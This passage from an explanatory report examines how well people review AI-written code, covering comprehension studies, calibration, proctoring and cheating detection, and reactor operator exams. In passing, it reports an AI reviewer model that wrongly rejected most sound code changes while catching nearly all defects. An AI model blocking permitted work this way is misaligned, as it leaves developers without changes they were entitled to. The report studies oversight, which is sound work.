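| Correct changes accepted | 90% | 60% |
| Faulty changes accepted | 60% | 20% |
| Discrimination, *d′* | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| Threshold, *c* | −0.77 | 0.29 |
| Right decisions if half the changes are faulty | 65% | 70% |
| Right decisions if a tenth are faulty | 85% | 62% |

A and B are almost equally good at telling correct changes from faulty ones, but A accepts far more of both. B therefore scores higher when half the changes are faulty, while A scores much higher when only a tenth are, because most changes should then be accepted. In that second case, a person who accepted everything without reading it would be right 90% of the time, more often than either A or B.

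Even so, B may be the better choice for a company in which a tenth of changes are faulty. Out of 1,000 changes, A would let through 60 of the 100 faulty ones and B only 20, but B would also hold up 360 correct changes, compared with 90 for A. B therefore stops 40 more faulty changes and delays 270 more correct ones, which makes it preferable if letting one fault through is worse than delaying about seven correct changes. That may well be the case for payment code, but not for a change to a button's colour.

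In Kaufman and Murali's study, programmers accepted 74% of correct assertions and 51% of incorrect ones. The same calculation gives a *d′* of about 0.62 and a threshold that leans towards accepting. With a neutral threshold and the same *d′*, they would have judged about 62% of each kind correctly. Their readiness to accept explains why they did worse on incorrect assertions, but the main problem was that they could hardly tell the two kinds apart. The calculation is approximate because it treats 86 people as a single reviewer.

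The lean towards accepting may have been reasonable. Programmers who usually see correct assertions have good reason to expect the next one to be correct, and may bring that expectation to a test in which half are wrong. This lean becomes overtrust when they accept more assertions than the actual fault rate and the consequences of a mistake justify.

The value of *d′* also depends on the assumption about bell curves. If reviewers either spot a fault or miss it completely, with no impressions in between, the difference between the two acceptance rates might be a better measure. That difference is 30 percentage points for A and 40 for B, which makes B look clearly better. Luck also matters when there are few items. If A judged ten faulty changes, A would accept four to eight of them about 90% of the time.

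*d′* measures how well someone did on the test, which depends on more than understanding. A capable reviewer who skims will get a low value. A reviewer who rejects a faulty change because of a harmless variable name will get credit for catching a fault they never saw, so examiners should ask reviewers to point out the fault.

### Calibration

Reviewers are well calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right. For example, when they say they are 80% sure, they are right about 80% of the time.

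Suppose a reviewer makes 20 decisions, claims to be 90% sure of each and gets 14 right. The reviewer was right 70% of the time and so was overconfident by 20 percentage points. The Brier score penalizes this overconfidence. It is the average squared difference between the reviewer's confidence, written as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Here the squared difference is 0.01 for each right answer and 0.81 for each wrong one, so the score is (14 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.81)/20 = 0.25. With the same 14 right answers, a reviewer who said 50% every time would also score 0.25, and one who said 70% every time would score 0.21.

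A reviewer's confidence ratings can show which changes need a second look only if the reviewer is more confident when right than when wrong. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this. A reviewer who reports 70% confidence in every change and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but the ratings don't distinguish the changes they judged correctly from the ones they misjudged.

Kaufman and Murali's programmers were about equally confident about correct and incorrect assertions, though they judged the incorrect ones much less accurately. Asking them which assertions they felt unsure about would therefore not have identified the incorrect ones. They rated their confidence from 0 to 5, and a 4 does not mean 80% sure, so the size of their overconfidence is unclear. Similarly, in Tufano and colleagues' study, developers with complete notes usually reported every planted problem and those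 working alone found about half, yet both groups were about equally confident in their reviews.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

A test that contains only faulty code can't distinguish a perceptive reviewer from one who rejects everything. Including correct code as a control solves this. Controls also help an employer tell whether training has worked. If Reviewer A simply became as cautious as B, A would accept about 21% of faulty changes instead of 60%, which would look like great progress on a test without controls. But A would also accept only 59% of correct changes, and would understand code no better than before.

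The clearest demonstration that a test of reviewers needs sound code as well as defective code comes from AI reviewers. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) compared eight models on planted defects in scientific code and on 69 changes without defects. The model that caught the most defects, 46 of 47, also wrongly rejected 40 of the 69 sound changes. It would have looked almost perfect if the test had not included those changes. Among the experiments with people, Zi and colleagues and Kaufman and Murali both used equal numbers of correct and incorrect items, and Kaufman and Murali's main finding depends on having both.

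Examiners can also vary the share of faulty items to test whether reviewers become more willing to accept code when faults are rare, as they may be in ordinary work. Varying the share also stops reviewers from working out that half the answers must be "reject". None of these experiments tested the effect of varying it, so the argument for doing so relies on calculations like the one for A and B. Making faults rare also requires a longer test. If a tenth of the items are faulty, a test needs 100 items to include ten faults.

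Confidence ratings take little effort to collect and make each decision more informative. An examiner can count only the acceptances that a reviewer was very sure of, then add those the reviewer was fairly sure of, and so on. This shows roughly how the reviewer would have done with stricter and looser thresholds, and whether the assumption about bell curves fits. The ratings measure overtrust, but none of these experiments tested whether giving them makes reviewers more careful.

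Warnings are the simplest remedy for overtrust, but a reminder about bugs did not prevent the mistakes made by students in Zi and colleagues' study. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers an AI system's notes only after they have submitted their own comments, so that the notes can't narrow their search. That is sensible, but they did not test it. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, people relied less on a language model's incorrect answers when the answers came with sources or when the explanations contained visible inconsistencies. A reviewer might similarly benefit from a link to the bank's documentation on timeouts, though the experiment did not involve code.

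## Explaining changes made with a coding assistant

Someone who changes a program with an AI assistant can end up with working code that they can't explain. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students add features to an unfamiliar web application, first without and then with the AI coding assistant GitHub Copilot. With Copilot, their code passed 71% more automated tests, but they scored 48% on questions about the code, compared with 52% without Copilot. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the experiment was too small to show whether Copilot affected understanding.

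### Eight questions about a codebase

The application stored sports data and had 3,818 lines of code. Students had 30 minutes for each feature. Their code passed an average of 4.2 of the feature's 13 tests without Copilot and 7.2 with it. After each feature, they had ten minutes to answer eight questions worth 15 points.

| Kind of question | Questions | Points | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| System objective | 1 | 2 | Say what the functions in a file are for |
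| Implementation | 2 | 2 | Name the files to change to add a new error message |
| Bug | 2 | 4 | Name the function to check if a form does not reset |
| Reverse engineering | 2 | 4 | Predict what would happen without a certain block of code |
| Open-ended | 1 | 3 | Explain how three functions work together when a user updates a profile |

One question was open-ended and the rest were multiple choice. Two researchers marked the written explanations from 0 to 3. An answer that had the main idea but missed a minor detail earned 2, and one with some relevant knowledge but a serious error earned 1. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the markers' agreement was 0.95 for answers without Copilot and 0.86 for answers with it. Both figures are much higher than the 0.57 for the summaries in Arvan and colleagues' study, perhaps because the open-ended question named the functions to explain.

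The example questions are mostly about the existing application, so a student could know exactly what Copilot had added and still lose marks. One student passed all 13 tests by pasting in Copilot's first solution but scored 5 out of 15 on the questions. Across the group, students who passed more tests with Copilot did not tend to score higher on them.

Every student worked without Copilot first, so that using it couldn't influence how they worked alone. By the time they used Copilot, they had spent half an hour in the same application and answered one set of questions about it. This familiarity should have raised their second score and may have hidden some harm caused by Copilot. Tiredness towards the end of the 110-minute session would have lowered that score. Qiao and colleagues argue in one place that the fixed order makes the lack of improvement more striking, and in another that the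 direction of the bias is uncertain. The second view is safer, because they had no way to measure either effect. Starting half the students with Copilot would have largely avoided the problem.

### Why 15 students can't show that there is no effect

A comprehension gap this large would be common whether Copilot had no effect (p = 0.59) or moderately harmed comprehension, so this result isn't enough to tell which is true.

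The standard deviation of the scores was about 3 points in each condition. If each student's two scores were moderately correlated (0.5), the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 15 percentage points worse with Copilot to 7 percentage points better. If the two scores were uncorrelated, it would run from about 20 percentage points worse to 12 better. The gap in Shen and Tamkin's trial was 15.4 percentage points, so Copilot could have lowered scores by about as much here without the experiment detecting it.

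If Copilot lowered scores by 10 percentage points, an experiment with 15 people would find a significant difference only about four times in ten, even if scores were moderately correlated. To show that there is no important effect, researchers have to decide how large a difference they can ignore, then check that the whole confidence interval falls within that limit. Assuming the same correlation, Qiao and colleagues would have needed about 65 students for an interval that extended only 5 percentage points either side of the result.

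Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, avoided the fixed order but also had a small sample. They randomly assigned 21 students to add a registration feature to an online shop with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. Comprehension averaged 0.59 out of 1 in the ChatGPT group and 0.62 in the web search group. The spread of scores gives a 95% interval for the difference from about 0.25 lower with ChatGPT to 0.20 higher.

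### Students who went back to the code

Qiao and colleagues also used screen recordings to compare the eight students who understood the code best after using Copilot with the seven who understood it least. The higher scorers switched from writing code to viewing it 10.8 times on average, and the lower scorers 2.3 times. Writing included accepting or pasting Copilot's code. The researchers call this switching back and forth a verification loop.

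The ratio of 4.7 to 1 overstates the difference, because the higher scorers switched between all kinds of activity more often. After writing code, the higher scorers turned next to viewing code 41% of the time, compared with 20% for the lower scorers. The lower scorers spent 24% of their time reading Copilot's responses, compared with 8% for the higher scorers.

Rereading the code after each change may well help people understand it, but the students chose how often to reread. As with the patterns in Shen and Tamkin's trial, the stronger students may simply have worked differently.

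### Sketches and a second task without AI

In their experiment, Alakmeh and colleagues tested students' understanding partly by having them sketch the parts of the system that mattered for the task and the connections between them. They gave up to two points for the parts and up to two for the connections. Like a written explanation, a sketch gives students no options to choose from, and a missing line shows which connection a student overlooked. Students also answered multiple-choice questions about the details, which included an "I don't know" option to discourage guessing.

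Alakmeh and colleagues argue that the similar averages hide large differences in how much people rely on AI. They classified eight students as "AI-steered" and ten as "understanding-gated", meaning they worked out a plan themselves but relied on AI to carry it out. The AI-steered students averaged 0.36 for comprehension, and the understanding-gated students averaged 0.76. This contrast is partly circular, because the researchers used the sketches and comprehension answers when classifying the students. Three of the eight AI-steered students did not have access to AI.

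The second task, in which everyone had to add a similar login feature without AI or the web, is more informative. Only three students finished it. None of the understanding-gated students did, although most of them had drawn sketches that earned full marks. Some got stuck on details such as how to use the database. This supports Wyrich and colleagues' objection to measuring understanding with editing tasks, since people can know how a system fits together, which is mainly what a reviewer needs, and still be unable to change it.

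### Questions about a student's own website

*(Im)Paired Programming*, an experiment with more people, did find a clear difference. In it, 54 computer science students built a website for a variant of noughts and crosses. Half used a coding agent that edited their files directly. The other half used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only short, general examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The researchers didn't tell the students that they would be asked questions about the code afterward.

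Each student then answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets in the questions. Six tested recall, for example by having students pick out the functions that existed in their code or say which of two equivalent snippets was theirs. The other six asked what a snippet was for, or how the website would change if the snippet changed.

The agent group built more accurate websites in less time but did much worse on the questions (d above 0.8, p < 0.002). Of the 27 students with the agent, 25 copied requirements from the task into their prompts, and these 25 averaged 65%, compared with more than 77% for the chatbot group.

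The agent group did worse on both kinds of recall question and on questions about purpose, but not noticeably worse on questions about the effect of a change. This weakens the case that using the agent makes people worse at oversight. People who type a function's name are likely to remember it, but a reviewer can look it up. Predicting the effect of a change is much closer to what a reviewer does. The researchers suggest that the questions about effects may have been too easy, or that students with the agent did understand how the website behaved. The lower scores on questions about purpose are therefore the best evidence in this experiment that using the agent weakened more than students' memory of the code.

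Afterwards, both groups had to extend their websites with only the chatbot to help, and did about equally well. The researchers' analysis suggests that students who had used the agent started with better code but understood it less, and that these two effects cancelled out. Students with higher comprehension scores did better on the extension, even after the researchers allowed for the quality of the starting code and for scores on a short test of web programming. This is some evidence that such questions measure something useful for later work, although the short test can't account for every difference in ability.

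Students' scores were also related to how they reviewed the agent's edits. The seven who accepted edits file by file at least once averaged 78%, while the six who at least once let edits through by sending another prompt averaged 62%. The file-by-file group also knew more about web programming beforehand, so careful reviewing may explain only part of the gap.

### The story of the work and how the code works

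An open-ended explanation can show which idea a person is missing, but a fluent one may describe how such a feature usually works instead of how this code works. Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, therefore compared developers' explanations with the code they had committed to the project's history. They also graded each developer's description of their process separately from their description of the solution.

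Ten professional developers used Copilot to build part of an unfamiliar golf application with about 67,000 lines of code. They had up to two hours and 15 minutes for six tasks, which had 136 automated tests in total. After each task, or when time ran out, an interviewer asked them to explain how they had worked with Copilot and to explain their solution.

The process score ran from 0 to 3. Developers got 1 for naming things they had done, and 3 for a coherent account of their approach, their reasons and how the work ended. They could get full marks even if the code was wrong. The solution score ran from 0 to 4 and depended on a correct account of what the code did.

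Suppose a developer asks Copilot to stop the payment function `charge_once` from charging a shopper twice after a timeout. Copilot changes one line:

```python
receipt = bank.charge(card, amount, key=order_id)
```

The function now sends the order number to the bank as a key. If the bank has already taken a payment with that key, it returns the first receipt instead of taking the money again.

The developer might say, "Shoppers were paying twice, so I asked Copilot for a fix. Its first version stopped them from trying again after a timeout, so I rejected it. The second one passed the tests and I committed it." This describes the process clearly and would probably earn 3 for that, but it would earn 0 for the solution because it doesn't explain how the fix works. The table applies the solution scale to other invented answers.

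| Score | What the scale requires | Answer about the new line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No explanation of how the solution works | "It's fixed, and all the tests pass." |
| 1 | Gets a central mechanism wrong | "The function saves a receipt before it contacts the bank." |
| 2 | Partial, or contains an important error | "It sends the bank the order number as well." |
| 3 | Correct but limited | "The bank recognises the order number and doesn't charge again." |
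| 4 | Correct, specific and broad | "After a timeout there is still no receipt, so the next press contacts the bank again. The key is the same, so the bank returns the first receipt, and the function stores it." |

In the results, though, Qiao and colleagues added the process and solution scores for the first two tasks into a total out of 14 and counted 10 or more as high understanding. A developer could reach 10 with full marks for process and only 2 out of 4 for each solution, so the total doesn't show the distinction between process and solution that makes the method useful. The solution score matters more for deciding whether someone should approve a change.

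The researchers split the ten developers at the median for tests passed and at the median for understanding. Eight were above both medians or neither. One of the other two passed 112 tests but scored 0 out of 14 for understanding, and admitted to not having really looked at the files. The other passed 31 tests and scored 10 for understanding, which is not far above the average of 8.5 among the four developers who were low on both measures.

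The developer who scored 0 must have known something about how they had worked, having just spent up to two hours doing it. The score reflects only what they said in the interview, so a follow-up question might have raised it. Other developers may have given good explanations without reading much code. The four who scored high on both measures spent 1.5% of their time viewing code and about a quarter watching the agent work. They might have learned how the solution worked from what the agent displayed, or partly repeated the agent's account.

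### Making questions from a change

Free-form explanations take time to collect and grade, so some researchers have built tools that write questions with known answers from a person's own code. Teachers call these "questions about learners' code". One tool, Jask, generates them for students' Java programs.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, the researchers wrote templates for the questions about purpose and change, and GPT-5.2, a language model, filled in the details. One template was for asking what would happen if the identifier of the game's status message changed while the rest of the website stayed the same. The model inserted the identifier from the student's own page. The answer was always that the message would never update, because the code that updates it would still use the old identifier.

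A tool could make a similar question about the new line in `charge_once`. First it would compare the old and new versions and find that `key=order_id` is new. It would then choose a template about replacing one value with another, and replace `order_id` with `new_key()`, a function that returns a different key every time. To find the answer, it could run the altered code with a simulated bank that loses its first reply:

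```python
class Bank:
    def __init__(self):
        self.receipts = {}
        self.payments = 0

    def charge(self, card, amount, key):
        if key in self.receipts:
            return self.receipts[key]
        self.payments += 1
        self.receipts[key] = "receipt"
        if self.payments == 1:
            raise TimeoutError
        return self.receipts[key]
```

The finished question might be: "The bank takes the money, but its reply gets lost. The shopper presses 'Pay' again. How many times does the bank take the money if `key=order_id` becomes `key=new_key()`?" The tool finds the answer by calling the function twice for the same order and reading the number of payments, which is 2 with the changed line and would be 1 with the original. Someone who thinks the shop's receipts table prevents the second payment will also answer 1, so 1 is a good wrong option.

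The tool can find this answer only because somebody wrote a simulated bank that takes the money before it times out. If the simulated bank timed out without taking the money, both versions would take one payment and the question would be useless. Questions made this way therefore work best for failures that somebody has already thought of. A language model could suggest other failures, but it might also get the answers wrong.

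The questions in *(Im)Paired Programming* seem to have been accurate. The researchers reviewed 40 of the purpose and change questions and found every answer correct. They also gave 12 recall questions to two students who hadn't seen the code. These students got 38% right, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the options did little to reveal the correct answers. But the researchers could write the templates in advance because everyone in the experiment was building the same website, and pull requests in a company have much less in common.

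When questions come from each person's own code, some people may also get easier questions than others. The researchers compared samples of the two groups' questions and found no obvious difference in difficulty. This problem would matter more to a company that compared reviewers by their scores, because a reviewer who mostly approves small, simple changes would probably get easier questions.

### Questions before a merge

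A company could require whoever approves a pull request to answer a few such questions before merging it. These four studies provide only indirect evidence about whether this would help, because all took place outside ordinary code review. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao and colleagues suggest that reviewers could ask a developer to explain the central mechanism, point to the relevant lines, describe a check or predict an unusual case. They say no one has tested whether the answers would add useful evidence in everyday development. Alakmeh and colleagues similarly recommend reviews in which developers explain their plan and show how they verified the AI's suggestions.

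To test the idea, a company could require a quiz for a random selection of pull requests, then compare how many faults reach customers from those changes and from the rest. Higher quiz scores wouldn't be enough evidence, because people might get better at the quiz without getting better at noticing faults.

The questions would also take time. The students in *Faster but Not Wiser* had ten minutes for eight questions, while Copilot saved them about 11 minutes on the first part of a feature. A quiz of that length after each small change could use up most of the time saved. Two or three questions would take much less time but would be too few to judge one person reliably. They might still be worthwhile if the aim is to make people look at the code again before approving it. A company could also ask questions only about changes where a mistake would be expensive, such as changes to payments.

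Reviewers who knew the quiz templates could rehearse their answers. If every quiz asked what would happen if a certain line were removed, reviewers would soon learn to check this before approving a change, which might improve their reviews. Memorising a general account of how payment keys work would be less useful, because a reviewer might repeat it even when the code generates a new key for every request. Graders would catch this error if they checked each explanation against the code.

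It is harder to stop people from using AI to write their answers. Alakmeh and colleagues cite a 2024 evaluation in which ChatGPT made some of the same mistakes as novices on comprehension questions, such as failing to follow a program's execution. A coding agent can now avoid that mistake by running the code. It can also write a polished explanation that a reviewer can submit without having read anything. An unsupervised written answer is therefore weak evidence of understanding. A colleague can get better evidence by asking an unexpected follow-up question in conversation, as an auditor would in an oral examination.

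Free-form explanations also need a grader. In *Beyond the Prompt*, three AI models (Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.6 Flash) graded each answer with access to the committed code, and two of the three had to agree on the final score. Agreement among the models was 0.88 for the process and 0.81 for the solution. These figures do not show that people would have given the same grades. They are also probably too high for new answers, because when agreement fell below 0.80, the researchers revised the scale and had fresh sessions of the models grade the same answers again.

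The human markers in *Faster but Not Wiser* agreed about as well as these models or better, but they used a different scale for a different question, so we can't tell from the figures which kind of grader is more consistent. *(Im)Paired Programming* compared a model with a person and found almost perfect agreement (0.96), but they were checking whether websites met a list of requirements, which is much easier than judging an explanation.

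A company that wanted a model to grade explanations should first have people grade a sample without seeing the model's marks. The sample should include fluent explanations that are wrong and clumsy ones that are right, to check whether the model gives higher marks for good writing. People would also need to check the code itself for faults that the model misses. If a reviewer wrongly explained that the original `charge_once` could never charge a shopper twice, and the model made the same mistake, it would give the explanation full marks.

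## Proctored exams and the detection of cheating

A score on an unaided test, one taken without AI, is evidence of understanding only if people really worked alone. Shen and Tamkin found in their early pilots that telling people not to use AI isn't enough. Examiners can also use proctoring, in which people or software supervise a test to prevent or detect cheating. In *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (2021), Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues tested proctoring by asking computer science students to cheat. The software flagged none of the six cheaters, and staff who checked the recordings caught one.

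### Six students told to cheat

The University of Twente in the Netherlands was discussing whether to adopt Proctorio, a browser extension that monitors a student's webcam, microphone and keyboard during an exam at home. It compares each student's behaviour with the group's and gives a suspicion score from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as suspicious by default. The exam software also filled the screen and blocked other tabs and programs.

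The researchers paid 30 volunteers to take a test like one from a first-year course they had already completed. Nineteen behaved as they would in a real exam. Five worked honestly but fidgeted, looked around or muttered, to test whether nervous behaviour caused false alarms. The other six cheated in ways they devised themselves, and could share ideas. The researchers asked them to focus on technical methods because an earlier informal test had shown that Proctorio could hardly detect cheat sheets.

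Several cheaters took the exam inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer running in a window, which left the real computer free for web searches and chat. Others kept an audio call open with a friend, and one used paper notes and a phone.

Nobody's score reached 60 under the default settings, and two honest students scored higher than any of the cheaters. The researchers then adjusted the settings for each cheater, knowing who had cheated. Three of the six stayed below the top fifth of scores whatever the settings. Another Dutch university recommends checking that top fifth by hand.

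The staff who reviewed the recordings knew the scores but not who had cheated. They watched a recording in full only if its score was above 30 and only spot-checked it if the score was 20 or lower, so they were unlikely to notice a cheater with a low score. They also found whole recordings too boring to concentrate on, and the webcams didn't show anything below the chest. They caught one cheater and wrongly suspected one of the 24 honest students.

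These rates are very uncertain because there were only six cheaters. The 95% confidence interval for the share of cheaters caught runs from 0% to 46% for the software and from below 1% to 64% for the reviewers. According to Motherboard, a Proctorio spokesperson pointed to three other studies with larger samples from more subjects. Computer science students who volunteer to outwit a system are better at it than most students, but this matters less for tests of code reviewers, who would generally have the technical skill to set up a virtual machine.

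Most of the students believed Proctorio would prevent cheating, and Bergmans and colleagues compare it to a placebo, which helps because people think it works. Some of the research they review is consistent with a deterrent effect. In one study of 147 students, those without proctoring scored 14% higher and took twice as long. In another, average scores in two online courses fell by 10% to 20% after proctoring began. But anxiety could also lower scores, and proctoring can change who takes the test. In a third study, 30% of participants withdrew from the proctored version, compared with 19% from the unproctored one.

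It may be fairer to compare online proctoring with an exam room, where people also cheat. *Online proctored assessment during COVID-19*, which used grades from a Dutch economics programme, found no convincing evidence that online proctoring led to more cheating than face-to-face proctoring. The study predates ChatGPT, so any cheating involved notes, websites or other people.

### What supervised exams reveal about unsupervised work

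More recent evidence suggests that proctoring limits the use of AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compared how long students spent on maths word problems, which AI can easily answer, and on problems with graphs, which it handled less well. After ChatGPT's release, the time spent on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems in unproctored assessments, but did not change detectably in proctored ones.

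Programming teachers can compare homework with exams in a similar way. *Argus* (Racovan, May and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for signs of AI use in homework for a C programming course at Purdue University. The system raises a student's suspicion score if, for example, at least 30 new lines appear at a rate of 15 or more a minute, or if the code uses features the course hasn't taught. In spring 2026, staff reviewed the highest scores and concluded that 267 of 584 students (45.7%) had used AI.

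Those students averaged 61.9% on three closed-book exams in a supervised room, and the others averaged 73.5%. The correlation between suspicion scores and exam results was slightly positive in 2020 (0.16) and clearly negative in 2026 (−0.54). This change, which came just as AI tools spread, would be hard to explain if the system were detecting only harmless habits.

The exam results don't show that AI use caused the gap, because struggling students may use AI more. They also aren't enough to confirm that any particular student used it. Students with one flagged assignment averaged 69.4%, not far below those with none, and many students do poorly on exams without cheating.

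### Five signals of cheating

Examiners can look for cheating in how people behave, in their answers, or in what they say afterwards.

| Signal | What looks suspicious | Innocent explanation | Who escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen recording | A chatbot window, or a finished answer pasted in | Pasting from one's own notes or editor | Someone with a phone or a second computer |
| Response time | A right answer in less time than the question takes to read | A lucky guess, or having seen a similar question | Someone who waits before answering |
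| Answer similarity | Two people with the same unusual wrong answers | The same training or the same misreading | People who get different answers from AI |
| Statistical misfit | Hard questions right and easy ones wrong | Uneven experience, or carelessness | Someone who cheats on every question |
| Follow-up oral question | Being unable to explain one's own right answer | Nerves, or difficulty with the spoken language | Someone who has studied the answer since |

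Response times are more useful for groups than for individuals. An 11.6% fall is easy to see across many answers, but one person's times vary far more than that from question to question.

How strongly matching wrong answers suggest copying depends on how tempting each wrong option is. Suppose two people working independently both miss the same six multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. If the wrong options are equally tempting, the chance that they pick the same one all six times is (1/3)⁶, or about 0.1%. If instead 80% of those who miss each question choose one option and the rest split evenly between the other two, the chance of a match on one question is 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66, and the chance of six matches is about 8%. The tempting wrong answers recommended for code quizzes, such as those that appeal to anyone who trusts the name `charge_once`, therefore make identical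 mistakes weaker evidence of copying.

AI has also made code similarity less useful for detecting cheating, because students no longer need to copy from each other. Racovan and colleagues ran MOSS, a widely used program for comparing students' code, alongside their own system. MOSS found only two or three suspicious pairs per assignment, far fewer than in earlier years.

Misfit statistics compare a person's right and wrong answers with the difficulty of the questions. Someone who scores five out of ten will usually get most of the easier half right, so getting only the five hardest right is unusual. In a code quiz, this could mean that the person had seen the hard questions in advance, or that they specialize in, for example, payment systems and had forgotten some basic Python syntax.

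Of these signals, only a follow-up question directly tests understanding, but it also takes the most effort to collect. Mare's *Online proctoring isn't just wrong, it's ineffective*, an opinion piece in Leiden University's newspaper, objects to picking a few students at random for an oral test during an exam because this distracts them, tests the subject in a different way and catches only a few unlucky cheaters. Asking the questions after the exam would avoid the distraction, and asking students who had already been flagged would catch more cheaters for the same effort.

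### When most flags are wrong

Suppose a detector catches 80% of cheaters and wrongly flags 5% of honest people. The share of its flags that are correct depends heavily on the base rate, the share of people who cheat. For a base rate of *p*, the share of correct flags is 0.8*p* / (0.8*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)). The table shows the results for 1,000 people.

| Share who cheat | Cheaters flagged | Honest people flagged | Flags that are right |
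|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 240 of 300 | 35 of 700 | 87% |
| 10% | 80 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 64% |
| 2% | 16 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 25% |

The first row resembles Shen and Tamkin's early pilots, which had no effective supervision. If better supervision deters most cheaters, conditions become more like those in the last row, where three out of four people flagged are honest. In that row, using the share of people flagged as the cheating rate would give 6.5%, when the true figure is 2%.

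If 2% of people taking an exam cheat, a detector must flag fewer than one in 1,000 honest people for 95% of its flags to be right. A test on 24 honest students is too small to show that a detector is that accurate.

A second check helps if its mistakes have different causes from the first check's. Suppose examiners question everyone the detector flagged, and 80% of the cheaters and 10% of the honest people fail the questioning. In the 2% case, about 13 cheaters and 5 honest people would fail both checks, so 72% of the remaining accusations would be right. But a person whose nervousness triggered the first flag may well do badly under questioning too, and then the second check would clear fewer honest people.

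Repeated testing makes false flags more likely. A reviewer who took one short quiz a week, with a 5% chance of a false flag each time, would have a 92% chance of at least one false flag in 50 weeks (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). If false flags resulted from stable habits, such as looking away from the screen to think, the same people would be flagged repeatedly.

Examiners rarely know their detector's error rates, because they rarely know who cheated. The Twente researchers did know, because they had chosen who would cheat. Racovan and colleagues didn't have this information, but they could run their system on homework from before AI assistants were widely available. The average suspicion score was 1.1 in 2020 and 0.5 in 2022, compared with 11.9 in 2026. The low early scores suggest that false alarms were rare in 2020 and 2022. They may have become more common since, if programmers who learn from AI-written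 examples now write in the same style without help.

### Privacy, disability and false accusations

Students at Twente worried about who would see their recordings and how long the university would keep them. They also worried about having to film their rooms and install a browser extension. A company that recorded its reviewers at home would face the same objections. It could also store confidential code in the recordings by accident.

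Proctorio can flag head and eye movements, sounds and leaving the room as suspicious. The reviewers at Twente noticed that it often flagged some students for looking away when they were restless or working on paper. People who have tics, use a screen reader aloud or need frequent toilet breaks would probably trigger similar flags. The Twente experiment can't show how often, because it asked five students to act nervous rather than testing the software with disabled people. A burst detector like the one at Purdue could also mistake dictated code for pasted code.

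Technical problems can also look like cheating. The one cheater reviewers caught at Twente had been locked out several times while switching screens, but honest students also had to restart because of technical trouble. Erasmus Magazine's *You're guilty until proven innocent* describes a student who lost her connection to the server during a programming exam. The helpdesk couldn't tell her which version of her answers had been saved, so she typed them all again and sent them to her lecturer. A detector that recorded only the second version would have shown a complete set of answers appearing very quickly.

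Because of such cases, a flag should only start an investigation. *Online Proctoring*, a guide from the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences, describes a process in which reviewers of recordings report possible fraud and a separate examination board investigates and decides. At Purdue, three staff members judged each case independently before agreeing on a verdict, and the typical case took a minute and a half. That is fast enough to be practical but leaves very little time to think of an innocent explanation. Many companies have no equivalent of an examination board, and an employee accused of cheating could lose their job.

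### The licensing exam for reactor operators

The US exam for people who run nuclear reactors relies much less on spotting cheaters afterwards. Candidates take it in person and spend much of it doing the job in front of an examiner. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates US reactors, publishes the rules in its manual *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* (2021). Candidates for reactor operator and for senior operator, who directs the others, must pass every part of the exam.

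The written part is multiple choice, and candidates need at least 80% to pass, with no rounding up of scores. Operator candidates normally have six hours. Senior operator candidates have three more hours for 25 extra questions, on which they need at least 70%. Candidates can't bring phones, and they must erase the memory of any programmable calculator.

In the walk-through, most first-time candidates do 15 tasks, some in the plant and most in the control room or a simulator. They perform or simulate each task while saying what they are doing, and the examiner can then ask follow-up questions. Some tasks require an alternative to the usual method. The NRC tells exam writers to avoid tasks that take one step or involve only looking up an answer.

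In the simulator part, up to three candidates work as a crew through two or three scenarios, each lasting 1 to 1.5 hours, but the examiners judge each candidate individually. If a candidate starts to make a mistake and a colleague corrects it, the mistake still counts against the candidate. If a candidate notices a colleague's mistake and doesn't correct it, the examiner may conclude that the candidate agrees with it.

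The exam also needs a precise standard for what counts as failure. The manual gives the example of an operator who must start a pump "if pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch". This standard is not objective and needs a lower limit, because an operator who waited until the pressure reached zero would still have met it.

### Drawing questions from a catalogue

The NRC keeps catalogues of the knowledge and abilities that operators need for each type of reactor, and rates the importance of each entry. It uses systematic and random sampling to choose the written exam's topics. Tasks in the practical parts normally have to meet a minimum importance rating. A plant's failure to teach an entry is not a valid reason to leave it out of those parts.

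If an exam has enough randomly chosen questions, examiners can use it to estimate how much of the whole catalogue a candidate knows. A candidate who knows 75% of the catalogue and never guesses would score at least 80% on a random 100-question exam about 15% of the time, but on a random ten-question quiz about 53% of the time.

Sampling also makes it harder to prepare for particular questions, but only if the questions stay secret. Everyone at the plant who learns details of the exam signs a security agreement and may not train the candidates. They must keep the material locked up or in the custody of someone who has signed. The NRC also limits how many questions and tasks an exam can reuse. Under *§ 55.49 Integrity of examinations and tests*, an exam is compromised if any activity, "regardless of intent", affected its fair administration or would have if nobody had noticed, so an instructor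 who accidentally hints at a question has compromised the exam. In *Information Notice No. 98-15* (1998), the NRC said that it had dealt with violations by replacing material, delaying or cancelling exams and taking enforcement action.

Nuclear plants may write, supervise and grade their candidates' written exam themselves, even though they have an interest in those candidates passing. The current regulation, eCFR's *§ 55.40 Implementation*, requires plants to follow the NRC's criteria and get its approval for the exam first. The NRC announced in *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) that it was revising its operator licensing rules, but this requirement was still in force in July 2026.

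### A reactor changes slowly, a codebase daily

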